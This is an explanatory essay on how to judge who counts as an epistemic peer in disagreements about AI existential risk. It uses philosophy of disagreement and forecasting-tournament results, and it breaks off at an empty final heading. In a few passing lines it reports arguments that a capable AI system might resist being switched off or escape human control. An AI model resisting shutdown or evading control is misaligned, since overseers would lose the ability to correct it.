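# Independent evidence of competence in disagreements about AI risk

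## Why does it matter who counts as a peer on AI risk?

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether it could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Some put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at tens of per cent, others at a fraction of one per cent. People on each side often explain the other side's estimates by doubting its competence. Philosophers have studied how much weight a capable person's dissent deserves, and how to judge whether someone is capable without first deciding who is right.

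### The two camps

The concerned camp consists of people who put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe this century at roughly 10% or more, and the sceptical camp consists of those who put it at roughly 1% or less. Many people fall in between.

Most published estimates are of p(doom), insiders' shorthand for the probability that AI ends in disaster. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects several. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current systems, said 10% to 20%. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said 10% to 25%, and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy 99.99%. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta and now the founder of AMI Labs, regards any number as a wild guess but thinks doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. At Anthropic, Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, the research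 on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. He wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10% (Shendruk, 2026, *Stop trusting the extinction math*).

These figures are not all estimates of the same thing. Scribner notes that some people mean extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. The figures also cover different time spans. King (2012), in *Disagreement*, warns that intelligent people fairly often mistake a difference over words for a difference of opinion, and such differences probably explain some of the spread in p(doom). They don't explain all of it, because when a 2023 forecasting exercise gave members of both camps the same written definition and deadline, the median was still 20% for the concerned participants and 0.12% for the sceptical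 ones.

Nobody calculates these numbers from data. Hinton told CNN that people who offer such probabilities are giving their gut feeling, and Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks the practice as making up a number and giving it a name. Shendruk complains that "10%" sounds scientific and so lends authority to a wild claim. A gut feeling can still be informative, as an experienced doctor's often is, but how informative depends entirely on who has it. A reader who wants to learn anything from LeCun's low estimate or Hubinger's high one therefore has to form a view of the person who gave it.

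### What makes someone a peer

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers when neither is better placed to judge some question. Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, took the term from Gary Gutting. Under Kelly's definition, peers must be equally familiar with the relevant evidence and arguments, and equal in general intellectual virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. Kelly means roughly equal, as when we say two people are the same height.

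Even so, King argues that hardly anyone meets the evidence condition on a complicated subject. He imagines two veteran metaphysicians who have published on the same problem, met at conferences and corresponded about it. They know many of the same arguments, but not all. The condition is even harder to meet on AI risk. An employee of a large AI company sees internal test results that outsiders do not, while an academic critic may know research on cognition that the employee has never read. By Kelly's conditions these two are not peers, but that doesn't settle which of them, if either, is the better judge. King thinks that even though strict peers are rare, your belief is open to question as long as it is unclear whether you are better placed than your opponent.

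A definition based on reliability suits the subject better. On this definition, an epistemic peer is someone about as likely as you to judge a given question correctly, setting aside the disagreement itself. Someone who has seen less evidence than you can still be your peer, because they may reason better about it. A colleague may be brilliant and well read, but she is not your peer on a question if you have good reason to expect her to get it wrong more often than you do. The disagreement is set aside because you already think your opponent is wrong, and if that counted against her, nobody who disagreed with you could ever be your peer.

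A person's reliability also varies from one question to the next. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, applies this to Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic who had warned on television that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus, a sceptic about extinction, grants that Coxon can report what people at the two companies think, having spent about three years there, but says that other parts of the warning lie outside Coxon's expertise.

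### Conciliatory and steadfast responses

*Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen, 2007) gives the standard example of how to respond when you disagree with someone you accept as a peer. You and four friends finish dinner and agree to add a 20% tip and split the bill evenly. You do the sum in your head and are confident that each share is $43, but one of your friends is just as confident that it is $45. The two of you have done this many times, and when your answers differed, she was right as often as you were. Neither of you is especially tired or has drunk more wine than the other. Christensen holds that you should become much less sure of $43 and treat the two answers as roughly equally likely.

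His argument depends on what you would have said before the bill came. You would have agreed that if the two of you reached different answers, you were equally likely to have made a mistake. You also knew that you would then have some convincing reasoning for your own answer. Now you disagree and each of you has such reasoning, but you had already allowed for that.

A second case from Christensen is closer to AI risk because it involves probabilities and some judgement. Two meteorologists with the same training study the same data. Their past forecasts have equally good Brier scores (the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, where lower is better). One now gives rain a 55% chance and the other 45%. Christensen says that here too each should move towards the other's estimate.

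Views that call for this kind of revision are conciliatory, while steadfast views more readily allow you to keep your confidence. Kelly defends a steadfast view on which, once you have thoroughly examined the evidence and arguments, the mere fact that a peer strongly disagrees does not make it unreasonable to keep your belief. He later supported this with a case that Christensen discusses in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*. The evidence supports a probability of 0.2 for some claim. One peer reads it correctly and says 0.2, and the other misreads it and says 0.8. If both move to 0.5, the person who was right has conceded as much as the person who was wrong, which Kelly finds implausible. Christensen replies that the careful reader has done nothing irrational, since she responded properly to evidence that happened to be misleading. The careless reader still falls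 short, because he ignored the further reason to move that the original evidence gave him. Philosophers have not settled the matter, and even *More hope for conciliationism*, a defence of the conciliatory side, grants that it is still an open question whether evidence of one's own fallibility should change one's beliefs about the subject at hand.

Whom people accept as peers can greatly change their estimates of AI risk. Suppose a concerned person who puts the risk at 20% and a sceptic who puts it at 0.1% accept each other as peers. If they split the difference, both arrive at about 10%, so she halves her estimate and he multiplies his by a hundred. If they average the logarithms of their odds instead, both arrive at about 1.6%. Christensen does not think conciliation has to mean splitting the difference, and he gives no formula for how far to move. Still, either result moves at least one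 of them out of their original camp. If each had thought the other a much worse judge of the question, both could have stayed close to their original estimates.

Steadfast philosophers need to assess their opponents too. Kelly accepts that you should give considerable weight to the opinion of someone who has more evidence than you, or who is less biased, unless you have some compensating advantage. So a sceptic with good reason to think Hinton better placed on this question could not use Kelly's view to justify giving Hinton's opinion little weight. According to Christensen, steadfast and conciliatory philosophers disagree about what you may rely on when you assess the other person.

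### The circular dismissal

Christensen's answer is a principle he calls Independence. When you decide how much weight to give another person's belief about a disputed claim P, and so whether to change your own, you should do it in a way that "doesn't rely on the reasoning behind my initial belief about P". The principle is meant to stop me from arguing that because P is true and she denies it, she is unreliable about P and her denial gives me no reason to reconsider.

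One problem with this argument is that she can use it too, to reach the opposite conclusion. Christensen also points out that a complete beginner could use it to dismiss any number of acknowledged experts. And someone who assumes after each of a hundred disputes that the opponent was probably wrong will build up a track record that makes them certain they are the better judge, without having checked a single answer.

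Under Independence, your reasons for believing P still count as reasons for believing P. To assess the other person's opinion, you may use facts about how you both reasoned, such as who was tired or which method each of you used, and what you know about common human failings. In Christensen's example, a friend is sure that her child is the best violinist in the school. You can discount her opinion because parents tend to overrate their children, which you know without having judged how well this child plays.

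Christensen allows that you can dismiss some answers at once, as you could have if your friend had said that each share of the bill was $450, more than the whole table owed. He thinks this would not be circular, because your confidence comes from a common-sense check that is far less prone to error than mental arithmetic, and you have no reason to think she ran it. Members of both camps may feel that they are in this position, since 20% can look as absurd to one side as 0.1% does to the other. But nobody has a check that reliable for the future of AI, and Christensen observes that people almost never dispute the beliefs that do deserve such extreme confidence.

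Remarks that come close to the circular argument are easy to find. In October 2026 LeCun told *Fortune* that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction and that Amodei was deluded (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). If he calls Amodei deluded because Amodei fears a disaster that LeCun is sure will not come, the argument is circular, since LeCun is using his own view of the risk to discredit someone who disagrees with it. LeCun also called effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long promoted concern about AI, "super toxic" (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). A charge that the movement warps its members' judgement would be different, because someone with no opinion about AI risk could investigate it. Marcus's description of extinction fears as absurd fantasies, by contrast, is a verdict on the disputed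 question, so it cannot also be evidence that the people who have those fears judge badly.

People who are worried about AI risk can make the same argument in the opposite direction. A researcher who is convinced that highly capable AI will escape human control can reason that LeCun denies a real danger, so his decades in the field count for nothing here. More often, she will say that sceptics underrate the pace of AI progress, or have not grasped why a capable system might resist being switched off, and infer that they are poor judges of the risk. But if her own high estimate rests on the same beliefs about progress and about how such systems behave, she is using her reasoning twice, first to estimate the risk and then to judge the sceptics' competence. Her complaint about the pace of progress would be stronger if the sceptics had published dated predictions that turned out to be wrong.

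Some philosophers reject Independence, and *What does determining that a disagreement is not a ‘peer disagreement’ mean?* argues that nobody can assess peerhood impartially. But the circular argument persuades only people who already accept its conclusion, so anyone who hopes to convince the other camp or an onlooker has a practical reason to look for a better argument.

### Four candidate markers

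The diners have a calculator and a long record of past bills, and the meteorologists find out the next day whether it rained. Nobody has a comparable record on existential catastrophe, which has never happened and would leave few people to check the predictions if it did. That leaves indirect evidence in the form of markers, which are observable facts about a person that someone might offer as signs of reliability. Four markers come up in arguments about AI risk.

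A person's forecasting record on AI progress shows how their predictions about what AI systems would be able to do, and when, compare with what happened. Predictions about scaling, which means improving AI models by training larger ones with more data and computing power, show who foresaw how far that method would go. Publications and scientific standing reflect how other researchers have judged someone's work. The ability to state the other side's view in terms its holders accept as their own may indicate that a person has understood it.

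## What makes a marker independent, and what makes it informative?

Any of the four markers could be useless in arguments about AI risk. Perhaps only people who already fear AI would accept it as a credential, or perhaps it reflects a skill unrelated to foreseeing catastrophes. It might also be as common among sceptics as among people who are concerned.

### Three tests

A marker is independent if you can check it and count it in someone's favour without relying on your own reasoning about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Its relevance is how strongly it predicts accuracy on that question, not just on easier ones. Its discrimination is how much more common it is in one camp than the other.

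A marker can pass any two of these tests and fail the third. Suppose people who have investigated industrial accidents are better judges of catastrophic risk, and equal shares of both camps have done such work. That experience would be easy to check and would help you choose between two individuals, but not between the camps. Chess ratings are also easy to check, and they would separate the camps if the concerned camp happened to play better chess, but there is no obvious reason to expect good chess players to be good judges of extinction risk.

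A failure of independence can be harder to spot. One complaint, for example, is that sceptics have not grasped why a capable AI system might resist being switched off. If the argument that it might resist is sound, people who accept the argument are probably better judges of the risk, and most of them are probably in the concerned camp. But only someone who already finds the argument sound can treat accepting it as evidence of competence. A marker that separates the camps almost perfectly is therefore suspect, because it may only restate what they disagree about.

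A marker can be useful even if it doesn't discriminate between the camps. If the camps do equally well on an independent and relevant marker, members of each camp lose one reason they might have had for dismissing the other.

Relevance is probably the hardest of the three to establish. There is no record on existential catastrophe to check markers against, so people have to argue from performance on other questions. Their opinions about relevance may also depend on their position in the dispute. Someone who thinks the danger comes from how AI systems learn will value technical skill, while someone who expects companies and regulators to stop a dangerous system in time will value knowledge of institutions.

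### Evidence about rival experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considered how a layperson could choose between two experts who contradict each other. His novice has no opinions on the subject, or isn't confident enough in them to use them in judging the experts. Someone who follows Independence is in a similar position, except that she has an opinion and must leave it out of the assessment. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

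A novice can use the experts' arguments directly or indirectly. Using them directly means judging whether the premises are true and support the conclusion. On AI risk, that requires her to answer the disputed question herself, so it cannot give her independent evidence about the experts. Using them indirectly means watching how the debate goes. If one expert offers a rebuttal to everything the other says, and the other has no reply to the first expert's points, Goldman thinks the novice may reasonably infer that the first knows more, even if she can't tell whether the rebuttals are correct. He warns that quick and fluent answers are a poor guide, since a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can give them without much expertise. This evidence doesn't presuppose an answer about AI risk as long as the novice counts replies without judging their quality, but then a bad reply counts as much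 as a good one.

Agreement among experts is weaker evidence when they follow each other. Goldman shows this with likelihood ratios, which measure how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. If an expert would accept a claim 75% of the time if it were true and 25% of the time if it were false, her acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of the claim. If a colleague agrees with her 80% of the time, whether or not she is right, the probability that both accept the claim is 0.75 × 0.8 if it is true and 0.25 × 0.8 if it is false, so the ratio is still 3. If the colleague had been equally accurate and had reached his view separately, the ratio would have been 9.

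A hundred researchers who all took their view of AI risk from the same few books, or from the same sceptical supervisor, may provide little more evidence than one. Anyone counting experts must also decide who is an expert. A person concerned about AI risk may want to count AI safety specialists, because they have studied the question most. A sceptic may reply that many of them chose the field because they were already worried. The count is independent only if both camps can accept the list of experts before they see the result.

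Goldman treats appraisals and credentials as another form of agreement, because examiners pass candidates who have mastered the methods and facts the examiners consider fundamental. A doctorate in machine learning shows that someone satisfied examiners in that field, and you can recognise that without taking a side on whether AI will cause a catastrophe. But praise for someone's wisdom about AI risk usually comes from people who share that person's view.

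Interests and biases are often easier for an outsider to check. Goldman cites Friedberg and colleagues, who compared published reports on new cancer drugs and found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. You can find out who holds shares in an AI company, or whose salary comes from donors worried about AI, without having any opinion about the danger. But both camps include people with something to gain, and it isn't always clear which view their financial interests favour. An AI developer might profit from calling its product harmless, or from presenting it as powerful enough to be dangerous. Goldman adds that a whole research community may overstate its evidence to attract funding, which outsiders find hard to detect.

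Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. In 2000, only a specialist could work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see the answer. If someone repeatedly gets such questions right in advance, a novice can infer that they have expertise without acquiring it herself. Luck is an especially poor explanation when a question has a huge number of possible answers, such as which series of steps will land a spacecraft on the Moon. Predictions about what AI systems will be able to do by a given date can also be checked publicly when that date arrives. A record of such predictions is about as independent as evidence in this dispute can be, and the main doubt is whether it is relevant to catastrophe.

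### How much reasoning to set aside

Independence comes in degrees, because a claim can differ from the disputed one and still be closely tied to it. For example, you could consistently expect fast AI progress and no catastrophe, or slow progress and a catastrophe in 2090. But suppose two people agree that the risk of catastrophe is 20% if progress is fast and 2% if it is slow. One is 90% confident that progress will be fast, so her estimate of the risk is about 18%. The other is only 10% confident, so his is about 4%. Their whole disagreement about catastrophe comes from their disagreement about pace. If she trusts his judgment less because he expects slow progress, she is relying on the reasoning she should be setting aside.

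She can judge his competence better once his predictions can be checked. If he said in 2022 that no AI system would pass a certain test by 2025, and one did, they can both see that he was wrong. The evidence may still depend partly on their dispute, since he might say that the system passed without really understanding the material, and they may disagree about whether such understanding matters. A more clearly worded prediction leaves less room for this objection.

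The pace of AI progress is evidence about the risk itself, because faster progress would probably bring dangerous systems sooner. It is also evidence about who forecasts well, because some people predicted it and others did not. Christensen's *Formulating Independence* gives a simpler case of the same kind. You and a friend disagree about a restaurant bill. You know that she often makes mistakes when the total contains 7s, and today's total contains three. You may use the total to judge how reliable she is today, but not to redo the sum and conclude that she must be wrong. Similarly, you may use past AI progress to score an opponent's predictions, but not to argue that the danger is real and that anyone who denies it has poor judgment.

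On large questions it is hard to say which evidence belongs to the dispute. In another of Christensen's examples, Dora thinks volcanoes killed the dinosaurs and Esa thinks a meteor did. Evidence from geology, biology and astronomy bears on the answer. Christensen suggests that Dora set aside how all her evidence bears directly on the volcano hypothesis, and treat her own opinion like the reading of an instrument whose accuracy she wants to check.

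He shows how this works with Alicia, who reasons her way to 99% confidence in a conclusion about some people's birthdays. She then learns that someone has slipped her a drug, and that 30% of the confident conclusions she reaches this way while drugged are wrong. It would be circular for her to repeat the same reasoning and decide that the drug had no effect. She should ask how often she is right when she is drugged and feels this sure, and so lower her confidence to about 70%. Someone who puts AI risk at 20%, or at 0.1%, can likewise ask how accurate people with her training, methods and record tend to be on questions like this, but she needs markers to answer.

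*More hope for conciliationism* proposes setting aside less, excluding only the reasoning that the disagreement puts in doubt. Suppose Rory and Max are equally reliable on common historical knowledge, and Max says that the Black Death never happened. Rory can't dismiss him by citing what everyone learns at school, but she can cite a magazine article she has read that goes beyond it. By the same reasoning, an engineer at an AI company could cite unpublished test results that a critic hasn't seen, but not arguments that both have known for years. The proposal doesn't settle where common knowledge ends, or what Rory should do if Max has read the article too.

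Setting aside too much also causes trouble. The camps may disagree about the pace of progress, whether AI systems will have aims of their own and how well governments would respond. If you exclude all of that, you may have little left with which to judge an opponent. Some philosophers worry that Independence would then require you to give way to a conspiracy theorist who rejects most of what you believe. Christensen answers that you need to move towards someone's view only as far as you have substantial independent reason to think them reliable. Without such a reason, you may keep some default trust in your own thinking. On this view, both camps could stay roughly where they are if they lacked good markers. On King's stricter view, both should become less confident if they don't know who is better placed.

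### Objections to Independence

Kelly thinks that conciliation based on Independence throws away good evidence. Besides the case of the peers at 0.2 and 0.8, he describes another in which both peers misread the evidence. They give a claim probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9 when the evidence supports only 0.2, and moving to 0.8 seems to make their unreasonable belief reasonable. Christensen replies, much as before, that each peer may have responded correctly to the other's opinion and still be unreasonable about the rest of the evidence. Two members of the same camp who find that their estimates of AI risk are close could be in this position.

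Kelly later argued that Independence is unnecessary. When an expert disagrees with me, he says, my total evidence may no longer support my belief, and that is why I can't use the belief to dismiss her. Christensen (2018), in *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case*, answers that this doesn't explain why her opinion should weaken evidence that was conclusive before. He compares two maths tests. In one, you know that the right answers are spread at random over five options, so you give option C, "15", a 20% chance before reading the question. Then you see that the question is 2.5 × (9 − 3), and you become almost certain of C. In the other test, you work out 15 first and then learn that you have taken a drug that makes people get four in five of these sums wrong. Your confidence should then drop to around 20%. Both times you have a sum that proves the answer is 15 and a statistic that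 suggests 20%, but the sum overrides the statistic only in the first test. According to Christensen, this is because the drug casts doubt on your ability to do the sum, so you cannot use the sum to remove the doubt.

Kotilainen (2021), in *Begging the Question Against a Peer?*, argues that Independence still needs modifying. Peers can often share a large body of evidence, which may settle their dispute without begging the question, even if appealing to it violates Independence. That may well be true of many scientific disputes, but no body of shared evidence has so far brought the two camps on AI risk together.

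Michael Arsenault and Zachary Irving object that you can sometimes use your own reasoning to dismiss an opponent. Suppose you are taking a maths test that sometimes includes decoys, wrong answers that look right at first. On a problem about dice, you nearly choose C, then notice that it counts the 2 twice, and choose A. Your friend, who is equally good at these tests, chooses C. It seems reasonable to conclude that she fell for the decoy, and your reason for thinking so appears to be the mathematics itself.

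Christensen replies that you have a better reason, namely that you seem to have spotted a decoy and she chose it. Even before seeing the problem, you could have said that you would probably be right in that situation. He then changes the test to include as many "double decoys" (correct answers that look like decoys) as decoys. In past disagreements of this kind, your friend has been right as often as you. Your reasoning about the dice is the same as before, but you can no longer dismiss her, so it can't have been what entitled you to dismiss her before.

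Arguments about AI risk can resemble the altered test. A concerned researcher may remember thinking that people could unplug a dangerous system until she noticed a flaw in the idea, while a sceptic may remember finding the case for catastrophe persuasive until he noticed a flaw in it. Each thinks the other has fallen for a decoy, and neither has a record of who is usually right in such cases.

Lord (2013), in *From Independence to Conciliationism*, argues against Independence with everyday cases. In one, you keep getting letters for Adams, who used to live in your flat. Priscilla, who sorts the post, sees the letters and believes that Adams still lives there. You know that only you and your roommate do. Under Independence, you may discount Priscilla's opinion because you have more evidence than she does, but you may not cite the evidence itself. Lord finds this bizarre, and imagines a referee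 who lets you say that you know more than Priscilla but blows a whistle when you start to explain what you know.

Lord also considers a version of the principle that covers only disagreements between peers. This version avoids such cases, but it no longer explains what is wrong with a beginner who dismisses experts because they disagree with him, and explaining that was a large part of the reason for accepting Independence. He concludes that conciliationists can't derive their view from any principle of this kind, although the view may still be true.

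Christensen's reply uses a forecaster called Wendy, who has the same weather data as you and an equally good record, including in past disagreements between the two of you. You expect rain and she doesn't. Even if the data do support rain, you can't dismiss her by saying so. He argues that if citing the evidence were legitimate in itself, it would be legitimate here. On his account, you can discount someone like Priscilla because you have evidence she lacks, and you can then cite that evidence to explain where she went wrong. This seems the stronger position, because it explains why the two cases differ. But the use of markers doesn't depend on it, since even if Lord is right, he has given no reason to object to comparing two people's track records.

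### What a single marker is worth

Suppose that either Ada or Ben is the better judge of AI risk, and that you have no idea which. The odds that it is Ada are 1 to 1. You then learn that a marker favours Ada, and you know that this marker favours the more reliable person 60% of the time. The chance of this result was 60% if Ada is the better judge and 40% if Ben is, so the likelihood ratio is 60/40, or 1.5. To update, you multiply the odds you started with by the likelihood ratio:

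new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = 1 × 1.5 = 1.5

Odds of 1.5 to 1 are the same as a probability of 60%. If you had started with a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that Ada was the better judge, the same marker would have raised it to about 27%.

The 60% has to hold for the disputed question. Suppose a marker picks out the better forecaster of next year's AI test scores 80% of the time, so its ratio for that question is 4. If skill at forecasting test scores has no bearing on judgement about catastrophe, the marker picks out the better judge of catastrophe only half the time, so its ratio is 1 and the odds don't move. If you think the skill is equally likely to carry over completely or not at all, the marker picks out the better judge 65% of the time, and its ratio is about 1.9.

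The two camps cannot agree on a ratio for a marker that isn't independent. If the marker is acceptance of the argument about switching off, a concerned person would put the ratio well above 1. A sceptic who thinks the argument is a blunder would put it below 1, because he would see acceptance as a sign of poor judgement.

A ratio of 1.5 is not enough to justify ignoring anyone. Suppose the concerned person at 20% and the sceptic at 0.1% average their estimates, weighting each by the chance that its holder is the better judge. A marker with a ratio of 1.5 moves the average from about 10% to 12% if it favours her, or to 8% if it favours him. If they average the logarithms of their odds instead, it moves the result from 1.6% to 2.7% or 0.9%. The choice of method makes more difference than the marker. Starting from even odds, the sceptic would need a marker with a ratio of 99, or several weaker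 ones that together amount to as much, to give her estimate only 1% of the weight. Even then, the weighted average of their estimates would be about 0.3%, three times his original estimate.

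## Have forecasting tournaments shown one camp to be more accurate about AI?

No forecasting tournament has yet shown that either camp forecasts AI better. Tournaments are the closest thing this dispute has to a record of each camp's past accuracy, because members of both camps answer the same questions about AI and are later scored. In the largest one, the experts were more worried about AI than the superforecasters, and they gave higher probabilities to the rapid progress that followed. But across all the questions that have resolved, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the most accurate participants were neither more nor less worried about AI than the rest. These results are also weaker evidence than the number of participants suggests, because many people were forecasting the same few developments.

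### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its staff wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether those who were more accurate on short-term questions tended to share a particular view of long-term risk.

They recruited 169 people. About half were superforecasters, generalists who had been among the most accurate forecasters in past tournaments, mostly on events less than two years ahead. Most superforecasters finished in the top 2% in some year of a geopolitical tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The other participants were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk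 in general. In its 2023 posts, the institute reported 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but in September 2025 it reported the reverse. One version must be a mistake, but the discrepancy doesn't affect the results.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the tournament ran. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then debated and revised them in online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone debated and forecast again. Participants could win prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030 once the answers were known. Participants could not wait until 2100 for a prize, so on the longer questions the organisers rewarded them for predicting what other participants would say. The organisers also paid for persuasive written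 arguments.

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 or reduce the world's population below 5,000. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Their estimates were proportionally closer for an AI-caused catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity, which the median superforecaster put at about 2% and the median AI expert at roughly four times as much. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, so part of the disagreement may come from a general readiness to expect disaster rather than knowledge about AI.

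The two groups only partly match the two camps. The median superforecaster belongs to the sceptical camp, but the median AI expert, at 3%, falls between the camps. Extinction is also narrower than existential catastrophe, so some participants would have given higher numbers for the broader outcome. The experts were not a representative sample of their professions either. People commenting on the announcement noted from the full report that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters, and that about half of the experts dropped out, against about a fifth of the superforecasters. Experts who stayed for the full four months were probably more interested in extinction risk than most of their colleagues, and perhaps more worried about it.

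Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views, despite the incentives to share good arguments. They think this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence impartially, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no result will arrive soon enough to prove them wrong. In support, they point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

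A more charitable explanation is that someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only once it is far more capable than the systems of 2022 would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. We can't tell from the tournament which explanation is right. Under either one, it will be hard to separate the camps by their scores, because two people who both say 30% get the same score whatever happens. The full report, as quoted by one commenter, found "surprisingly high levels of agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators" between the participants most and least concerned about AI.

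### What the scores showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Those questions were about AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The institute published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened, and the last column divides the experts' figure by the superforecasters'.

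| What happened by mid-2025 | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on MATH (competition maths problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Best AI score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Best AI score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

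On average the experts gave these outcomes 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. Neither figure is impressive, but the superforecasters were clearly more surprised.

The superforecasters came closer than the experts on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both fields, which made them less accurate on AI and more accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. This suggests that part of each group's success on a given subject came from a general expectation of fast or slow change. It doesn't show that any individual expert was too optimistic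 about everything, because the climate experts and the AI experts were mostly different people.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The best and worst of the groups the institute compared were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the level of the bottom 3%. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, which predicted either no change or a continuation of current trends. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. On such questions, a cautious person with no understanding of AI can score as well as someone who understands it well.

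The institute then compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. This comparison matters most for peerhood because it sorts people by their beliefs about risk rather than by profession. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Median risk estimates did not differ consistently between the most and least accurate quarters of participants. A record on these questions is an independent marker of competence, but it did not distinguish between the camps.

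That result combines questions on every subject, so a participant who correctly expected rapid AI progress but wrongly expected cheap hydrogen could get a middling score. The institute's summary gives no correlation for the AI questions alone. One might expect it to favour the concerned side slightly, because the group with the higher median estimate of AI risk also gave higher probabilities to rapid progress.

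 But if the most and least worried participants largely agreed about the near future, any such correlation was probably weak.

The real correlation could also be modest even though the measured one is near zero. With 169 people, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.08, and 38 questions measure skill imperfectly. Suppose the scores correlate at only 0.5 with participants' real forecasting skill, and skill correlates at 0.2 with their view of AI risk. The correlation between scores and risk estimates would then be only about 0.1, which a sample of this size could easily miss. The tournament is therefore evidence against a strong link between short-term accuracy and either camp's view, but it provides little evidence about a weak one.

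### How much the AI surprises count for

Someone in the concerned camp might still point to the four AI outcomes. Each ratio in the table is a likelihood ratio in favour of the experts' forecasts as the better guide. If the four outcomes were independent, you could multiply the ratios:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

(The product uses the unrounded figures.) If you had started with even odds on which group was the better guide to AI progress, you would now be more than 98% sure it was the experts.

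The four outcomes were not independent, though. If they had been, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 500 by the experts' figures and about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'. Probably nobody in the tournament thought the chance was that low. A participant who had learned in 2022 that an AI system would reach gold level at the Olympiad by 2025 would have raised her forecast for MATH, and probably for the other tests too. All four results came about largely because language models improved faster than most people expected, so multiplying the ratios counts that one surprise four times.

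The opposite extreme is to assume that any future with an Olympiad gold would also have contained the other three results. The probability of all four is then the probability of the gold, which was 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. The combined ratio is 3.7 in the experts' favor, which turns even odds into a 79% probability for the experts.

A simple model shows why more tests of the same kind add so little. Suppose the groups disagreed only about whether progress would be fast, with the experts giving this a 25% chance and the superforecasters 10%. They agreed on how likely each result was if progress was fast, and that none would happen otherwise. The ratio of the experts' probability to the superforecasters' would then be 2.5 for one result, for four together or for forty. The real ratio for the tournament is probably much nearer to 3.7 than to 65.

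Even a ratio of 3.7 may be too high. The institute highlighted these outcomes because they were surprising, and a fair calculation would include all the AI questions. The ratio also compares experts with superforecasters, and the experts may have done better because they knew the field, regardless of their views on its dangers.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews related evidence from the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. At first, both AI experts and superforecasters badly underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. By the second year, the machine learning researchers had improved, while the superforecasters' estimates were still too low. Steinhardt took the later forecasts from the 2022 tournament, so his results largely repeat that tournament's evidence rather than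 adding to it. They fit the idea that people in the field learned from their first mistake sooner than outsiders did.

Forecasters do not always underestimate AI progress. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, analyzed an earlier AI tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus and found that forecasts were not too slow or too fast overall. Someone who always expects rapid progress will look more perceptive in a period like 2022 to 2025 than in a slower one. You need results from several periods to tell skill from a fixed expectation that happened to suit one of them.

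### How many questions would be enough

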